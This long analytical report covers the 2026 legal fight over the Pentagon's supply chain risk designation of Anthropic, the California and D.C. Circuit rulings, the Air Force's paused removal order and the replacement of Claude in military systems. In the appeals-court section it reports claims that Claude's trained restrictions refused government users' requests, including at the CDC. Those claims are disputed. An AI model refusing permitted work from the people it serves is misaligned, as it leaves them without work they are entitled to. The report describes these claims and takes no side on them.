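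The exception fits better with a milder view of the risk, in which Anthropic is an unreliable supplier but not a saboteur. On that view, the Pentagon could use its products where they were especially valuable and avoid them elsewhere. Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, had allowed exceptions from the start. But the officials who described the NSA's permission said it came from Wiles, so it may not have gone through Davies's process.

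The NSA's exception did not automatically cover contractors. A missile maker might have wanted to use Mythos to check its control software for flaws, for much the same reason as the NSA. Under the July instruction, it would probably have needed special permission.

### Whether losing Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament"

One recently departed senior official told the Times that shutting down use of Mythos would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament". The phrase usually describes a country giving up a weapon that its rivals keep. In spring 2026, no rival country was known to have a model like Mythos, and by August American experts estimated that China's best models were perhaps six months or less behind. For offensive work, losing Mythos would have meant giving up a lead, which is a real loss but a smaller one than unilateral disarmament.

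The argument is stronger for defensive work. The flaws in the Pentagon's networks exist whether or not the NSA looks for them, and a six-month lead gives it only about that long to repair them before an adversary can search with a similar tool. In June, Shanahan expected open-source versions of these capabilities within "a few months, at most". The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, also warned that month that advanced AI could sharply change cyber threats within months. If these forecasts were right, even a short delay in finding and fixing flaws could matter.

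The argument also depends on whether the NSA had an alternative. At the Politico summit, Michael called Mythos "the first of many", and OpenAI had announced a competing tool, GPT-5.5-Cyber, a week earlier. But in May the NSA could not easily switch to OpenAI. The newest versions of ChatGPT needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which require a lot of electricity and specialized liquid cooling, and classified networks had too few of them. Mythos could run on older chips. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon also did not cover the NSA.

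The White House had approved a $9 billion request to address the chip shortage, but Congress still had to agree, and building the data centres would take time. If the NSA had given up Mythos that spring, it would probably have had no comparable model on its classified networks.

Parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5 in June, apparently for less than two weeks, with no public sign of lasting damage. This is weak evidence that the loss mattered little, because some teams may have kept older versions and the agency would be unlikely to announce a missed operation. Little public evidence supports the officials' side either. Many of them spoke anonymously, and outsiders cannot tell how many serious flaws Mythos found that other tools had missed.

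### Whether a rival model could replace Mythos

Mythos was unlikely to remain the only model of its kind for long. Michael predicted at the summit that Google, xAI and other companies would soon follow OpenAI with competing models, according to MeriTalk. A few weeks later, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, which suggests that officials were already taking at least one rival's model seriously.

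A competing model would weaken the officials' case only if it were about as good as Mythos at finding flaws and the NSA had the chips and the contract to use it. Its maker's announcement cannot prove that it is as good. Even if both conditions were met, the agency might want to keep Mythos too, since different models may find different flaws.

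## Whether the removal was lawful

Neither court ruled on the Air Force's letters to contractors. The courts reviewed the two designations behind the Pentagon's ban, and the California court also reviewed the February posts by Trump and Hegseth. Contractors' obligations to the Air Force therefore depended on which designation was still in force. The FASCSA designation never lapsed and was the main legal support for the July instruction.

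### The March injunction in California

On March 26, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California blocked Trump's order to all federal agencies, Hegseth's directive and the Section 3252 designation. Her preliminary injunction lasts until the court decides the case.

Her ruling, reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, gives examples of how far the two posts reached. Under them, the National Endowment for the Arts could not have used Claude to design its website, and a company that ran its customer service chatbot on Claude could not have worked for the military. Lin wrote that measures this broad did not appear to serve the government's stated security interests.

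The injunction restored the situation that existed on February 27. The Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could still change suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed on April 2 but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

After the injunction, the Air Force could not rely on Section 3252 to demand removal. Losing that authority mattered less because the Pentagon's lawyers had already told Lin that the Section 3252 designation required little of contractors. According to Mondaq's *ICYMI Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War*, they said it did not apply to a project unless Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on it, and that the Pentagon could still forbid other uses of Claude but would need a different legal basis. The FASCSA designation was an obvious candidate, and Lin had no power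 to review it.

### The refusal of a stay in Washington

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on March 11 to suspend the FASCSA designation while the case continued. On April 8, Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused in an unsigned order in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). They settled the request by comparing the harm to each side, without deciding whether the designation was lawful. They wrote that the case raised "novel and difficult questions" on which earlier decisions shed little light.

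The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably lose money it could never recover. But they noted that the dispute had brought it some favourable publicity, and that the company had not shown that the measures had silenced it. They called its position "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". A stay would have made the military keep dealing with an unwanted supplier during a war.

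The judges' order is weak evidence that the designation was lawful, since they also thought Anthropic's challenges were substantial enough to justify a fast schedule. The order mattered much more in practice, because it left the designation in force through the spring and summer, when the Air Force issued its May order, the AFRL memo and the July instruction.

The judges described a ban on using Anthropic as a subcontractor on Pentagon work that did not apply to a contractor's other business. It was less clear whether the ban covered an engineer with an ordinary Claude licence. For the AFRL memo to be lawful, at a minimum the government's broader reading of the ban had to be correct, under which contractors could not use Anthropic's products at all in Pentagon work.

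### Judge Lin's final judgment

By the summer, both sides in the California case agreed that Lin could decide it from the written record, according to Parloff, who covered the July hearing live for Lawfare. On August 27, the District Court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

On free speech, the government did not dispute that its measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking out. The main issue was why officials had acted. Trump and Hegseth had both accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military. Lin concluded that they were complaining about public pressure rather than hard bargaining, because she found that the private negotiations had been respectful and that Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers.

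The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same measures against a company that refused its terms quietly, not just that it could have. Lin noted that Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude and gave the company a high security clearance. Nothing in the record mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press. The government cited the continuing negotiations as proof that it was not retaliating, but Lin thought they suggested that officials were willing to make a quiet deal once they had punished Anthropic in public.

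The government also asked Lin to apply the more lenient test that courts use when the government acts as an employer or a customer. She refused because the measures went well beyond ending the government's own contracts, and she found that the government would have lost under that test anyway. At the hearing, she asked the government's lawyer whether it could cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

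Lin also found that the designation violated due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. It had damaged Anthropic's reputation and taken away its right to compete for government work. In such cases, the government must normally give a company notice and a chance to respond before it acts, unless the matter is urgent. Lin relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier. It concerned Hesai, a laser sensor maker that the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company" without properly hearing from it first.

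She saw no urgency in Anthropic's case, since the Pentagon decided when to install any new version of Claude. She also thought a hearing could have changed the outcome, because the Pentagon's assessment depended on a "core misunderstanding" of how Anthropic's technology works that the company could easily have corrected.

#### The statute and the Michael memorandum

Michael had argued in his memorandum that restrictive contract terms made Anthropic a supply chain risk under Section 3252 because they gave it "an operational veto". Lin disagreed because she read the law as dealing with covert acts, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Even with the greatest deference to the Pentagon, she found no basis for suspecting that the company would commit sabotage.

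Hegseth had also failed to follow the required procedure. He stated that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. He sent six identical notices to congressional committees without the discussion of alternatives that the law requires. Under the Pentagon's rules, the risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

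The memorandum was the only analysis supporting the designation, and Michael wrote it one business day after Hegseth announced the decision. By August, the government had stopped defending the memorandum's main warning. Lin concluded that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext. She admitted Michael's "very close" email of March 4 as further evidence of this, but said she would have reached the same conclusion without it.

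#### What the judgment blocked

Lin decided to set aside the Section 3252 designation and Hegseth's directive, and to permanently bar agencies from carrying out the measures. She left the exact terms to a separate order. The government had asked her to return the designation to the Pentagon for correction while leaving it in force, but she refused because the faults went beyond procedure. She also denied a seven-day pause.

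Lin did, however, reject Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, as well as some claims against agencies, including NASA, that had taken only interim steps. She also left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier and to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute who had supported the government in the D.C. Circuit, agreed with her that "national security cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review". But he thought she had given too little weight to the operational uncertainty that a supplier like Anthropic creates. Her judgment, though, allowed the Pentagon to avoid that uncertainty by changing suppliers.

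The judgment removed the formal threat that Air Force contractors could lose military work over unrelated dealings with Anthropic. It came five days before the September 1 deadline, which the Air Force had already suspended. It did not affect the FASCSA designation, so the Pentagon could still object to the use of Claude on its own contracts.

### The D.C. Circuit's decision

Before the May 19 argument, the D.C. Circuit told both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them. At the hearing, Katsas and Rao, both Trump appointees, questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth's judgment. Bloomberg Government reported that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box". Henderson openly criticized Hegseth's decision.

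The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one on September 25, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Rao joined it. Katsas began with the fact that Anthropic trains Claude to follow a set of principles and prevents it from doing certain tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons. According to Katsas, such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. He added that the dispute over a recent overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as needed.

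FASCSA covers, among other things, the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. The majority held that this does not require a bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the judges as accepting that Anthropic had "noble intentions". But they held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

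On this reading, ordinary training can count as manipulation, so Anthropic's lack of a back door into a deployed model no longer matters much. The Pentagon also could not avoid the problem by keeping an old version because, the judges wrote, it could not use AI systems "trapped in amber".

The majority's holding on less intrusive measures matters most to contractors. Anthropic had argued that Hegseth could have limited the ban to sensitive uses. The majority held that he could choose "a clean break" over "a granular inquiry into every possible use of Claude" by each prime contractor. If that is right, a manufacturer cannot defeat the exclusion by showing that its use of Claude, such as scheduling engine maintenance, is harmless.

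Anthropic also complained that Hegseth had claimed urgency to avoid giving it advance notice. The majority held that any mistake was harmless because the Pentagon had sent its supporting materials on March 19, Anthropic had responded, and Hegseth had refused on June 3 to reconsider. The judges also rejected the due process claim, finding that the need to move quickly justified hearing from Anthropic afterwards.

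#### Henderson's dissent

Henderson disagreed about the word "manipulate", which comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Judges often interpret a general word from the more specific ones beside it. She concluded that "manipulate" covers only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts, and that Congress did not mean to include "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that the company replacing Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

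The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, says she argued that Anthropic did fall within the definition of a supply chain risk. The passages quoted from her dissent show that she argued it did not, so the summary probably omits a "not" by mistake.

The majority's reading fits the words "any person", and a soldier whose software won't carry out an order is in the same position whether or not its maker meant well. But the reading is hard to limit. A drone maker that programs its aircraft not to fly near airports also manipulates a product in a way that denies a function. The secretary would still have to find that excluding the company was necessary for national security, although the majority did not examine such judgments very closely.

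The majority's reasoning also has a gap. The majority treated the restrictions trained into Claude as the security risk, but the dispute was about two contractual limits that Anthropic could not enforce technically. Signing the "any lawful use" clause would have removed those limits without changing Claude's training. The best answer is probably that a company that refuses the clause is more likely to train its next model to refuse too. That is a prediction about Anthropic's future conduct, and Lin had found little evidence for a similar prediction.

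#### What the ruling meant for contractors

The ruling confirmed that the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its information systems, whether its own staff or its contractors had installed it. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the panel delayed the ruling's effect. The delay did not help contractors, because the designation had been in force since March and the court had never suspended it.

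The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which had joined TechNet's brief for Anthropic, argued in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the court had widened the conduct that counts as a supply chain risk and left contractors less certain of their position. A supplier can easily avoid sabotage, but it is harder to know which product restrictions a future secretary will consider dangerous.

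### Why the courts reached opposite results

The two statutes look alike but differ in a few important words.

| | Section 3252 (California) | FASCSA, Section 4713 (Washington) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" |
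| Effect on the technology | Surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise degrade" it | Surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Technology covered | National security systems | Information technology much more generally |
| Measures the court reviewed | The designation and the Trump and Hegseth posts | Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain |
| Result | Set aside | Upheld, 2–1 |

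The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower Section 3252 definition. Both courts could be right about the statutes, because a company that openly builds limits into its product might not be an adversary trying to subvert a system but could still be a person who manipulates one.

Katsas and Lin also disagreed about the Constitution, and the wording of the statutes does not explain that disagreement. Their free speech analyses partly concerned different speech. Katsas asked whether the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for supporting more regulation of AI, and found that it had acted because the company refused a contract term. Lin focused on Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon's terms. This focus made the government's case much harder, because Michael had complained in his memorandum about the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the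 press".

The two courts also had different measures before them. Lin considered the measures together, including a ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic that the government admitted had no basis in statute. A contract dispute does not explain a ban that extreme. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon work, which the company's refusal explains much better than it explains the ban.

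The judges also had different records. The Washington record included Anthropic's response to the Pentagon's evidence and Hegseth's June refusal to reconsider, which helped the majority find that the late notice had done no harm. In California, Lin had detailed declarations about Anthropic's technology that the government did not rebut, and the government's admission that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. That admission mattered less under the Washington majority's reading of FASCSA, because a supplier's product can be a risk even if every competitor's product carries the same risk.

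Lin and Katsas also drew different conclusions from similar facts. Lin gave little weight to Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but Katsas reasoned that past refusals of government requests showed that Anthropic's restrictions could stop official work.

Both courts said they owed the Pentagon deference on national security, but Lin still required a concrete reason to suspect Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit majority was more willing to accept Hegseth's judgment. According to the Clearinghouse, the majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of his job.

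The due process rulings are the hardest to reconcile. Lin relied on the D.C. Circuit's *Hesai* decision to hold that Anthropic should have had a hearing beforehand. A month later, a panel of the same court accepted a hearing afterwards because it thought the Pentagon had needed to move quickly. Lin's point that the Pentagon controlled its own updates is a strong reason to doubt that urgency, at least for the software already on its systems.

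### The position in December 2026

On October 13, Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic argued that the case raised "questions of exceptional importance" and that the ruling conflicted with Supreme Court decisions, the D.C. Circuit's own precedents and Lin's judgment. It also repeated its complaint that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required. The supposed conflict with Lin's judgment is a weak argument on the statute, given the difference in wording, but a better one on the constitutional claims.

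Frazier (2026) supported the company's reading of the law in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*. He criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

Full courts rarely rehear cases, but in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full D.C. Circuit would probably rehear this one. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, but Henderson's dissent contains an argument the other judges could use for taking the case. Even if they agree to rehear it, the designation will stay in force unless they also suspend it.

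No decision on the petition or government appeal against Lin's final judgment appears to have become public by early December. The government had earlier appealed only her March injunction. WIRED, as summarized by Bot Mutiny, expected that appeals in the two cases could take years.

For now, the Pentagon may exclude Anthropic from work on its contracts, but it may not use Hegseth's directive to punish a contractor for unrelated business with the company. The July instruction's requirement to remove Anthropic products from weapons and control software was therefore probably within the Pentagon's power. The AFRL memo is harder to defend if it did cover systems with no connection to Pentagon work.

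The legal basis for the reported threat to a contractor's entire Pentagon business is also doubtful. FASCSA lets the Pentagon exclude a risky supplier, but nothing in the September ruling suggests that the Pentagon may also exclude a manufacturer for being slow to remove that supplier's software. The Pentagon could still quietly pass over such a company, which might struggle to prove why it had lost the work.

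## Why the Air Force reversed itself

The Air Force has never publicly explained the stand-by message. In the published passages, it only warned contractors that its guidance might change again depending on the lawsuits. The New York Times reported no reason from the Pentagon official who called the pause temporary.

The reason therefore has to be inferred from the timing and from what the Air Force chose to suspend. It may have been waiting for the courts, or found that it had asked for removal too quickly. The military may still have needed the software, or the Air Force and the Pentagon may have failed to coordinate. Several of these could be true at once.

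### Waiting for the courts

The lawsuits are the only explanation that the Air Force's own words support, and by mid-August there was a good case for waiting. In the spring, lawyers writing on JD Supra had thought the D.C. Circuit might rule on the FASCSA designation within weeks of its May 19 hearing, but nearly three months later it still had not. Contractors that hurried to remove Claude might have been spending money unnecessarily. The Air Force could wait several weeks without missing the Pentagon's September 29 deadline.

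Breaking Defense probably overstated the danger in July when it warned that, if the government lost, a judge could make agencies and contractors undo much of the removal work. Judge Lin's March injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, so a defeat would more likely have made the work unnecessary than forced anyone to reverse it.

But nearly all of this was already true when the Air Force sent the July instruction. The injunction dated from March, and the FASCSA designation had been in force the whole time. On July 15, around when the letter went out, Mayer Brown told contractors to expect final rulings in both cases "in the coming months". The pending lawsuits alone therefore can't explain why the Air Force changed its mind a month later.

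The California judgment came too late to be the cause. The D.C. Circuit's decision in favour of Hesai, the laser sensor maker, came on August 18 and may also have been too late. Even if it came in time, it gave the Air Force little reason to stop, because the appeals judges sent Hesai's label back to the Pentagon without cancelling it, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted. That leaves one court event between the two messages as a possible cause.

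### The hearing on July 30

Lin heard both sides in the California case on July 30, about two weeks after the July instruction and two weeks before the stand-by message. According to Parloff's (2026) live account for Lawfare, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, she began by saying that the government's evidence looked much as it had in March and that its position had, if anything, got worse.

The government's lawyers could hardly have left the California hearing expecting to win. But a loss there would not affect the FASCSA designation, which mattered most to contractors, and two of the three judges in Washington had sounded sympathetic to the Pentagon in May. An official following both cases would probably have expected the Pentagon to keep that designation, as it later did.

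The government's statements about contractors are a better clue. When Lin asked about Hegseth's February ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic, James Harlow, for the Justice Department, answered that the ban was no longer part of the case and that Hegseth had no legal authority beyond the purchases covered by Section 3252. Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, replied that Hegseth's post was still public.

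Two weeks earlier, the Air Force had reportedly put contractors' entire Pentagon business at risk. Its letter was narrower than Hegseth's ban, because a company could comply and still use Claude for civilian work. But the penalty was similar, and Anthropic could have shown the letter to Lin as evidence that the military was still threatening companies with more than the law allowed. A government lawyer who learned of the letter would have had good reason to want it suspended.

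There is no direct evidence that this happened. In Parloff's account of the discussion of Lin's five prepared questions, nobody mentioned the Air Force's letter. Harlow said the Pentagon was still winding down its use of Anthropic products and would finish by September 30, and did not suggest a pause. A lawyer worried about the threat could also have asked the Air Force to withdraw only the threat and keep the deadline.

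Another exchange makes it less likely that the Air Force paused removal to help the government in court. Lin asked whether any agency had expanded its use of Claude, which she said would seem inconsistent with believing that Anthropic was going to poison its model. She suggested that later conduct can reveal intent. Harlow objected that the answer could involve confidential national security information and said he would need a week to prepare one.

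While that question was unresolved, the stand-by message was awkward for the government, because letting contractors keep Anthropic's software suggested that the danger was not urgent. Lin made a similar point about the government's talks with Anthropic over Mythos in her August judgment. She did not mention the stand-by message in her account of the facts or her discussion of remedies. If the Air Force had sent it to improve the government's position, the Justice Department would probably have told her about it.

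No later letter to contractors has become public, which is also slight evidence that the lawsuits don't fully explain the reversal. If the Air Force was waiting only for the courts, it had reason to write again after the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon on September 25. It may have thought another letter unnecessary because the Pentagon-wide deadline was four days later, or it may still be waiting, since Anthropic's request for a rehearing is apparently undecided.

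### A deadline that was too early

The September 1 deadline was earlier than the Pentagon's, so the Air Force could drop it without asking anyone for an exception.

A company that received the July instruction in the middle of the month had just under seven weeks to comply, which was long enough to cancel subscriptions. But earlier in the phase-out, one contractor told Reuters, in the report carried by Air Force Times, that recertifying military systems that ran on Anthropic's products could take months, because a changed system must be tested and approved again. Contractors may therefore never have been able to meet the September deadline for some weapons and control software.

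The practical explanation could also account for what changed between July and August. AFRL had asked its contractors to report every use of Anthropic's products by August 1, about two weeks before the stand-by message. Officials might have learned from those reports that Claude was in more places than they expected, or in systems that nobody could recertify by September. But nobody has published the reports, and the large manufacturers that received the July instruction may not have had the same reporting date.

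Asking for exceptions would have been slow, because each one needed a risk plan and the approval of Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer. If many suppliers were running late, the Air Force would have faced many applications that she might refuse. With a general pause, it avoided that work until at least September 29.

Contractors may also have asked questions that the Air Force could not easily answer, though no such exchange has become public. Mayer Brown found that some companies had received demands under contracts that did not contain the relevant supply chain clause. If several of the country's largest manufacturers had followed the firm's advice to question unclear demands and record their costs, the Air Force would have had to consider how much its early deadline might cost.

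The main problem with this explanation is that the Air Force's message gave no date and linked its guidance to the lawsuits. Officials who find a deadline too tight usually set a later one, and they could have moved this one to September 29. Lockheed's prediction of "minimal impacts", if accurate, also suggests that at least one large contractor was not in serious trouble.

### Whether the military still needed the software

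The Times explained the reversal as "Hegseth's dilemma", in which he wanted to punish a company deeply embedded in the defence industry without handicapping the military. This was the reporters' own interpretation. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's copy of the article, no official says that a weapons programme needed Claude or that Hegseth ordered the pause.

The wording of the stand-by message gives the idea some support. Removing products that "interface with" Air Force systems could have interrupted the service's own work. If a contractor's maintenance program stopped exchanging data with an air base, for example, the base would notice the problem before it showed up in the contractor's finances. But the phrase may just be legal wording for anything connected with Air Force business.

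However, the Pentagon had already stopped using Anthropic's tools in Maven, the software that helps it analyse intelligence and suggests targets for airstrikes in the war with Iran. It is therefore unclear why it would need them in contractors' software. The most likely reason for the pause is that the contractors' software would have taken longer to change.

The NSA's need for Mythos does little to explain the reversal either, because the agency already had its own permission to use it. That exception shows that the government would exempt a product it valued highly enough, but there is no similar evidence that it valued the software in contractors' inventories that much.

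No official has admitted that the military needed Anthropic's products, but that is not strong evidence that it didn't. The government was arguing in court that Anthropic threatened national security, so an official who thought contractors could not do without its products had good reason not to say so in writing.

### Poor coordination

The Air Force may have overreached in July, and the Pentagon may then have told it to pull back. The early deadline, the reported threat to Army and Navy business and the conflicting demands from different offices suggest that nobody was checking every letter. But if the Pentagon had only wanted to correct the deadline, the Air Force could have moved it to September 29 instead of reversing the order.

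It is also possible that the Air Force acted alone in August and surprised the Pentagon. The official who insisted to the Times that the mandate was absolute might have been covering for the Air Force. But an official who wanted to overrule the Air Force could have called its guidance a mistake, and this one described it as temporary.

The Times placed the episode among other reversals by the Trump administration. In 2025 the government blocked Nvidia from selling one of its AI chips to China, then allowed the sales in July after Trump met the company's chief executive. The short-lived June export order on Anthropic's models was another reversal. This record makes confusion a more plausible explanation, but it is not evidence of who decided what in August.

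Poor coordination could explain why contractors received contradictory letters, but not why the Air Force sent the second one when it did.

The Air Force most likely reversed itself because of its early deadline and the lawsuits. It had set a deadline that the Pentagon did not require. By mid-August it was about to hold contractors to that date while two courts were preparing to rule, and it had little to lose by dropping it. Contractors' replies are a more likely trigger than the July 30 hearing, since the government apparently never told Lin about the pause. This explanation is still an inference, but it doesn't assume a secret military need or a quarrel between the Air Force and Hegseth.

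### Whether the Army and Navy paused too

Nobody has reported that the Army, the Navy or any other Pentagon office sent contractors a similar message. The Times named only the Air Force, whose message presumably also covered the Space Force.

The lack of reports is weak evidence, because the public knows about the Air Force's two messages from a single newspaper article. The Army and Navy may also have had nothing to suspend. Nobody has reported that either set a September 1 deadline, so they may have left their contractors with the Pentagon's later one.

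Civilian agencies are a poor comparison for the Air Force because Lin's injunction had blocked Trump's order to them since March, so they did not need a change of policy to keep using Claude. Most were still working with Anthropic in late July, and Mongan told Lin that only two had paused their contracts.

The Pentagon did not pause removal from its own systems, and the official referred to Air Force guidance. Together, these facts suggest that the Air Force alone decided on the pause.

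If so, the lawsuits are less likely to fully explain the reversal. They affected every service equally, so a policy of waiting for the courts should have come from Hegseth's office or from Davies and reached Army and Navy contractors too. As far as anyone has reported, only the Air Force had set its contractors a September 1 deadline.

### Records that could settle the question

The full text of both letters would help most, because it should show who signed them and which legal authority the Air Force cited. If the Air Force relied on Section 3252 in the July letter, which Lin had blocked, it may have suspended the letter to avoid violating her injunction. The lawsuits would then be a much better explanation of the reversal than they now seem.

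Emails from July and August between the Air Force, Davies's office and the Justice Department could show who asked for the pause, although the government might withhold some as confidential legal advice. The reports that AFRL collected by August 1, and any requests for more time, would show whether contractors were struggling. Applications to Davies for exceptions would be the best test of military need, because the applicant had to claim that the work was mission-critical and that nothing else could do the job.

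Letters sent by Army and Navy contracting offices during the same weeks would show whether the pause went beyond the Air Force. The large manufacturers probably have some of these letters, since many work for all three services.

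## What changed in military AI work

The Air Force's stand-by message applied only to software that contractors held. In the same weeks, the Pentagon was still removing Claude from its own staff's systems, and the NSA was testing Mythos under separate permission. A manufacturer could therefore keep using Claude in a maintenance program in August even if an intelligence analyst at a military headquarters had already lost access to it.

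Palantir, a contractor, makes Maven, but military staff use it in operations, and officials counted it among the military's own systems when they described the removal.

### What the military used Claude for

On the military's classified systems, Claude's main job was to turn large amounts of unsorted information into summaries that people could read.

Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that Claude sat "on top" of existing software in a few tightly controlled places and worked more like a chatbot than an agent (a program that carries out many steps by itself). It had no connection to "effectors", so it could not launch a weapon.

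A model can influence a strike without controlling a weapon. McNamee, citing the Washington Post, reported that Maven, with Claude inside it, was helping to find targets in Iran in real time and rank them by priority. If a model summarizes the evidence about a site badly, the site may get the wrong priority, and an officer with little time may not check the original reports.

Claude's full role in targeting is not public, according to *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026), a Bloomberg report from May carried by The Star. A senior defence official quoted in the report would not say whether AI had played any part in a strike on a primary school in Iran, because an investigation was still open.

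Pentagon staff also used Claude for more ordinary work. Reuters reported on March 19, in a story carried by the radio station WDEZ, that they widely used Claude Code to write software and used Claude to search large datasets. Some developers had built agents with it to sift through data. Kahn's comparison with a chatbot therefore seems to fit Claude's use on the classified networks better than its use by the Pentagon's programmers.

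Claude was never added to GenAI.mil, so people who used AI only through that platform did not lose access to it. The Pentagon built GenAI.mil for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors, and officials had planned to add Claude soon after the launch. The dispute with Anthropic ended that plan, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

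### Why replacing Claude took more than a new model

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones". That is probably true of installing a model, but not of changing the prompts and programs around it.

A prompt is the set of instructions given to a model. Programs like Maven send a model prompts that their engineers wrote in advance, then pass its answers to other software. Suppose Claude always puts the date first when it lists vehicle sightings. If another model puts the location first, the next program may misread the list or reject it. An engineer has to rewrite the prompt, change the program that reads the answer, and test both again.

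Early results from the Pentagon's own trials showed that models responded differently to the same prompts, and testers got better answers when they tailored the prompts to each model, the senior official told Bloomberg. Maven used many prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) that people had built with Claude Code. One of Reuters' sources said that Palantir would have to install another model and rebuild parts of its software.

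Replacement systems also need security approval. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. If every use of Claude had needed that long, the Pentagon could not have met a six-month deadline. If Michael's later account of the removal is right, at least the most important systems were switched over much faster. The military may have sped up the approvals, or decided that changing the model inside Maven did not count as introducing a new system.

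The launch of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil is better documented. Konkel and Kelley (2026), in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*, reported in June that OpenAI expected it in early July. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reported that it went live on August 31 "after months of security testing". That was about eight weeks later than expected, even though the launch was for unclassified work.

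But a Pentagon official told the New York Times that the department had recently integrated a version of Gemini within four days of its commercial release. Google had already been supplying models to the Pentagon for months, so the engineers were probably updating a product that the department was set up to use. Adding a new supplier takes longer, which is one reason to have several in place before a dispute starts.

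Users have to adjust too. Someone who has worked with Claude for months knows which answers to check twice. Kahn worried that people would keep looking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. She studies automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and thought the risk would be slightly higher early in the changeover. The heaviest users, who had built the most customized workflows around Claude, would be the most exposed.

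On March 17, two senior officials gave different impressions of how hard it would be to replace Anthropic's products. Michael told a defence conference that workflows were "very similar" across the leading models, so the disruption was "minimal", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO ‘pretty confident’ about life after Anthropic*. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran off Anthropic's products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Both could be right, since a new model may do a job well once it is running. Stanley's estimate is more useful for judging what happened to military work during the transition.

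### How far the removal had gone

Parts of the military moved away from Claude at different speeds. Rozouvan and Barton report in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* that Colonel Arlon Smith of the Marine Corps said on March 20 that his service would not use Claude in Maven. The forces fighting Iran were still using Claude.

Officials described the progress of the removal four times between August and October, and their figures do not rise steadily. In the last of these accounts, the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. The BBC reported this on October 5, and 정 (2026) summarized the BBC's report in Korean in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*.

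| When (2026) | Who gave the figure | Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Michael, in an interview with Breitbart reported by Harici | Over 90% | Anthropic software deleted from all Pentagon systems |
| August | Officials, in the Times article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer | Close to 100% | Military systems that had used Claude Gov and now use another model |
| September 10 | Michael, speaking to reporters including Vincent | About 90% | Work on classified systems moved to other suppliers |
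| Early October | The Pentagon, in the BBC report summarized by 정 | All | Use of Claude and other Anthropic products |

These four reports of progress probably don't all use the same measure, because that would mean the military went backward, from nearly finished in August to about 90% finished in September.

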